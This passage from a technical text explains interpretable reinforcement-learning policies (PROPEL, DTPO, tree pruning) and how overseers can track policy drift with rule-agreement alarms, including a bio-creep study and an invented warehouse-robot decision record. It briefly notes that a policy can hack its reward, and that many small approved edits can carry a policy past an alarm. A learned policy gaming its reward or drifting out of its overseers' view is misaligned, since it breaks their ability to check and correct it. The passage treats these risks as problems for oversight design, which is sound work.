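2. Hold the program fixed and add a small neural correction $f$, so that the combined policy is $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, scales the correction.
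3. Improve $f$ by policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters in whichever direction improves the combined policy's results.
4. Fit a new program to $h$ by imitation, using DAgger to collect the states.
5. Replace $\pi$ with the new program, discard the network and go back to step 2.

The earlier formula for balancing a pole from its angle and turning speed was $10\theta + 2\omega$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the network learns a correction of roughly $10\omega$ plus some small irregularities. The combined policy is then about $10\theta + 3\omega$. The fitting step recovers that formula without the irregularities, and the next round starts from it. In residual learning, by contrast, the opaque correction stays in the policy permanently.

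Verma and colleagues also prove a bound on *regret*, which here means how much worse PROPEL's programs do on average than the best program in the chosen language. Training tries to minimise a cost, so lower is better. If $R_T$ is the expected regret after $T$ rounds, measured in that cost, then for some constant $C$

$$R_T \le C\Big(\beta + \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon + 1/T}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the policy gradient and $\beta$ is its systematic error. The projection error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the program the fitting step finds and the one it should have found. More rounds shrink $1/T$, but they don't remove $\beta$ or $\varepsilon$. With $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.14 after 100, and it never falls below 0.1. Projection error therefore limits how good the programs get, but it doesn't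 accumulate over rounds.

That last result depends on assuming that the cost is convex over policies, meaning that averaging the outputs of two policies gives a policy whose cost is no higher than the average of their costs. Real control tasks can easily violate this. One driver may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but a car that averages their steering hits it. Verma and colleagues note that errors do accumulate in similar analyses without this assumption.

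The bound also compares PROPEL only with other programs in the same language, so an overseer can't use it to tell how much performance the owner gives up by requiring a readable program. And because it measures regret on the training objective, a program can have low regret and still hack the reward.

### Faster laps and more crashes

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL in 2019 on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They started from a slow hand-written controller and compared the results with neural networks trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds, then the number of runs out of 25 that crashed. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

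| Track | Hand-written controller | Neural network | PROPEL, short programs | PROPEL, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0) | 79 (6) | 94 (1) | 78 (1) |
| E-Road | 323 (0) | 90 (7) | 119 (1) | 79 (1) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0) | 101 (10) | 147 (3) | 110 (4) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0) | – (17) | 125 (4) | 119 (6) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0) | – (23) | 257 (4) | 236 (9) |

PROPEL's programs were much faster than the controller and crashed less often than the networks. They could also be very short. One program for the accelerator aims for an engine speed of 0.45 when the car is within 0.011 of the track's centre line, and 0.39 otherwise. Starting from the controller also helped. When PROPEL began from a DDPG network instead, most runs crashed on the two hardest tracks.

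Regular projection keeps a policy readable, but it doesn't keep the policy the same as its first rule. On G-Track, the original controller averaged about 37 kilometres an hour and the PROPEL programs about 122, so the programs must have chosen different actions. Their agreement with the controller may be very low. They were also somewhat less safe than the controller, which never crashed. An owner who cared more about crashes than lap times would have had good reason to go back to the controller.

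The programs also seemed to cope better with unfamiliar tracks. The median program finished a lap in 10 of 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, compared with 2 for the median network. The reason may be driving speed rather than readability. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that programs from an earlier, related method coped better because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track, but about three-quarters of those finished one unfamiliar track and 69% finished another. Only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, but all four finished both of their unfamiliar tracks. So a projected program needs its own tests in new conditions, like any other policy.

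Fitting the policy more closely can also undo the benefit of projecting it. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) presents a fitting step that edits the previous program instead of starting over, which should make successive rules easier to compare. In a pendulum test, four rounds of imitating a fixed network produced a short formula that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. By round 56, the program matched the network more closely but had grown to 121 symbols and performed only slightly better.

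### Training the tree itself

A developer can avoid projection by making the policy a tree from start to finish. DTPO, the method in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and works out which action probabilities should rise or fall in the states it visited. It then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, but keeps the old one if the new one doesn't improve the training objective. A neural network helps estimate values during training but never chooses an action.

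With at most 16 leaves, DTPO's trees averaged 494 points on cart pole, against 367 for VIPER's. VIPER was at a disadvantage there because the networks it copied averaged only 306. On the pendulum, where those networks did well, VIPER's trees did better than DTPO's, scoring −207 against −628. Each average covers only three random seeds.

Training a tree directly is often hard because a tree, unlike a network, can't change a little at a time. DTPO learns a whole new tree in every round, so each batch of experience has to be large enough to cover everything the old tree did, or the new tree will lose some of that behavior. DTPO can also get stuck with a mediocre tree that no single update improves.

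*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) reports a different difficulty, with a method that builds a tree while learning to act. Before each move, the program can run tests such as "is $x$ at most 1?", and it has to choose the move from the results alone. The tests become the tree's branching points, and the moves become its leaves. In a grid of four squares, the best small tree has one test and goes right from the left column, otherwise down. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, found that tree in only 3% of runs, compared with 50% for the best ordinary policy, which chooses moves directly from the position.

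Training is difficult because the program has no information about which square it is in until it queries for it. The value of a move then depends on which squares the policy tends to visit, and those change whenever the policy does. Training often produced a policy that repeated the same move forever. When Kohler and colleagues used a task without this difficulty, the same kind of training reliably found the best tree.

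On a version of cart pole with a maximum score of 200, the best settings for the question-asking method averaged 139 points, while a typical tree made by imitation scored 185. Kohler and colleagues therefore recommend imitation, or trees whose structure the developer fixes in advance. But imitation can also miss a good rule. In the four-square grid, one perfect teacher went left after reaching the goal, which did no harm but meant it used three different actions. A tree with two leaves can't copy three actions, so imitating that teacher often produced a poor tree even though a perfect two-leaf tree existed.

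### Recording each edit

Once a person has a revised rule, they may want to shorten it or remove a branch they distrust. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes a method for doing this. It tries removing the parts of the tree that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree, and accepts the edit only if the return stays high enough. It logs each accepted edit with the tree's new size and return.

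The test limits how much return the tree can lose in each edit and sets a floor for the whole process. Suppose the original tree earns 500 points, and the developer allows a loss of 25 per edit and sets a floor of 400. After the first edit, the tree must still earn at least 475. If it earns 480, it must earn at least 455 after the second. The return can keep falling this way, but not below 400. Without the floor, twenty acceptable edits could in principle reduce the return to zero.

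Noise makes such a test less reliable than it looks. In one published set of lunar lander results, the return fell from 237 points with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. The standard deviations of the returns were roughly 90 to 170 points, so a developer who runs too few test episodes could accept a bad edit or reject a good one.

Removing rarely used branches is also a safety risk. A branch that brakes for a child may never be used in ordinary test episodes, so deleting it wouldn't lower the return in those tests. The developer should test every edit on rare and dangerous states, score it on the true reward, and record how often the edited rule agrees with the previous rule and with the first one. The study pruned trees distilled from finished networks, and it didn't test whether people found the pruned trees easier to read.

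### Many small approvals

When an overseer accepts a revised rule as the new reference, rule agreement returns to a high value and the approved change stops setting off the alarm. But small revisions can add up. If ten revisions in a row each change the action in a different 3% of states, each agrees with the one before it in 97% of states, while the tenth agrees with the original rule in only 70%.

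Drug regulators call a similar problem *bio-creep*, in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the last approved one, but quality gradually declines. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of two accuracy measures and worsened neither by more than five percentage points. The table gives the final value of one measure, specificity, the share of healthy patients the software correctly clears. In one simulation, the proposed updates got slightly worse each time. In the other, they improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better.

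| Each update had to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version so far | 78% | 80% |
| (No updates allowed) | 79% | 70% |

In one simulation, comparing each update only with the last version let accuracy decline. In another, comparing only with the first version failed because the software had improved so much that a much worse update could still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version worked in both, though it slowed good updates somewhat. In a third simulation, with large improvements, average specificity over the whole run was 75% under this policy and 77% when each update only had to match the last version.

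These safeguards depend on the patients staying much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such procedures lose their guarantees when the data change over time. The same problem arises when a robot moves to a new warehouse, so an overseer should rerun the old rules on current test states instead of relying on their old scores.

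The overseer should keep the first rule permanently as a second reference. Agreement with the latest approved rule measures recent change, while agreement with the first rule measures total change. If agreement with the first rule is low, someone should review the whole current rule, since the people who approved each small edit may never have looked at the result as a whole. The overseer should also compare each new version's true reward with that of every approved version, as in the simulations. Keeping every version is practical because small rules take up almost no storage and run quickly.

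### A decision record for one alarm

This record is about a warehouse delivery robot, and all of its numbers are invented. Under the first rule, the robot brakes for any obstacle within four metres. An earlier revision lets it slow down instead of braking in wide aisles if the obstacle is more than three metres away.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Agreement with the last approved rule was below the preset limit of 90% at three checkpoints in a row |
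| Scores at the latest checkpoint | Agreement with the last approved rule 88%, and with the first rule 81%. The best six-leaf tree matches 96% of actions (95–97% over ten refits) |
| Region of disagreement | The policy departs from the last approved rule in 120 of 1,000 test states. In 80, it slows down instead of braking for obstacles two to three metres away in wide aisles. In 30, it does the same near people in narrow aisles. The other 10 are scattered |
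| Effect on ordinary deliveries | Over 2,000 simulated deliveries each, the policy averaged 94 seconds with 4 collisions, the last approved rule 106 seconds with 5, and the first rule 118 seconds with 4 |
| Effect in the stress test | When a person stepped out in a narrow aisle, the policy collided in 15 of 500 runs. Each of the two rules collided in 2 |
| Decision | Reject the checkpoint. Edit the six-leaf tree so that it always brakes near people in narrow aisles, and deploy the edited tree itself |
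| Reason | The change in wide aisles saves time with no sign of extra collisions. The change in narrow aisles is dangerous, and a one-branch edit removes it |
| Retest of the edited tree | On new episodes, it averaged 97 seconds with 4 collisions in 2,000 deliveries, and 2 collisions in 500 stress-test runs |
| References from now on | The edited tree becomes the latest reference. It agrees with the first rule in 85% of test states, and the first rule stays on file. If that figure falls below 70%, a person reviews the whole rule |

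If the policy had collided no more often than the two rules in the stress test, the same agreement scores would have supported accepting the unedited six-leaf tree, if it also passed the same tests.
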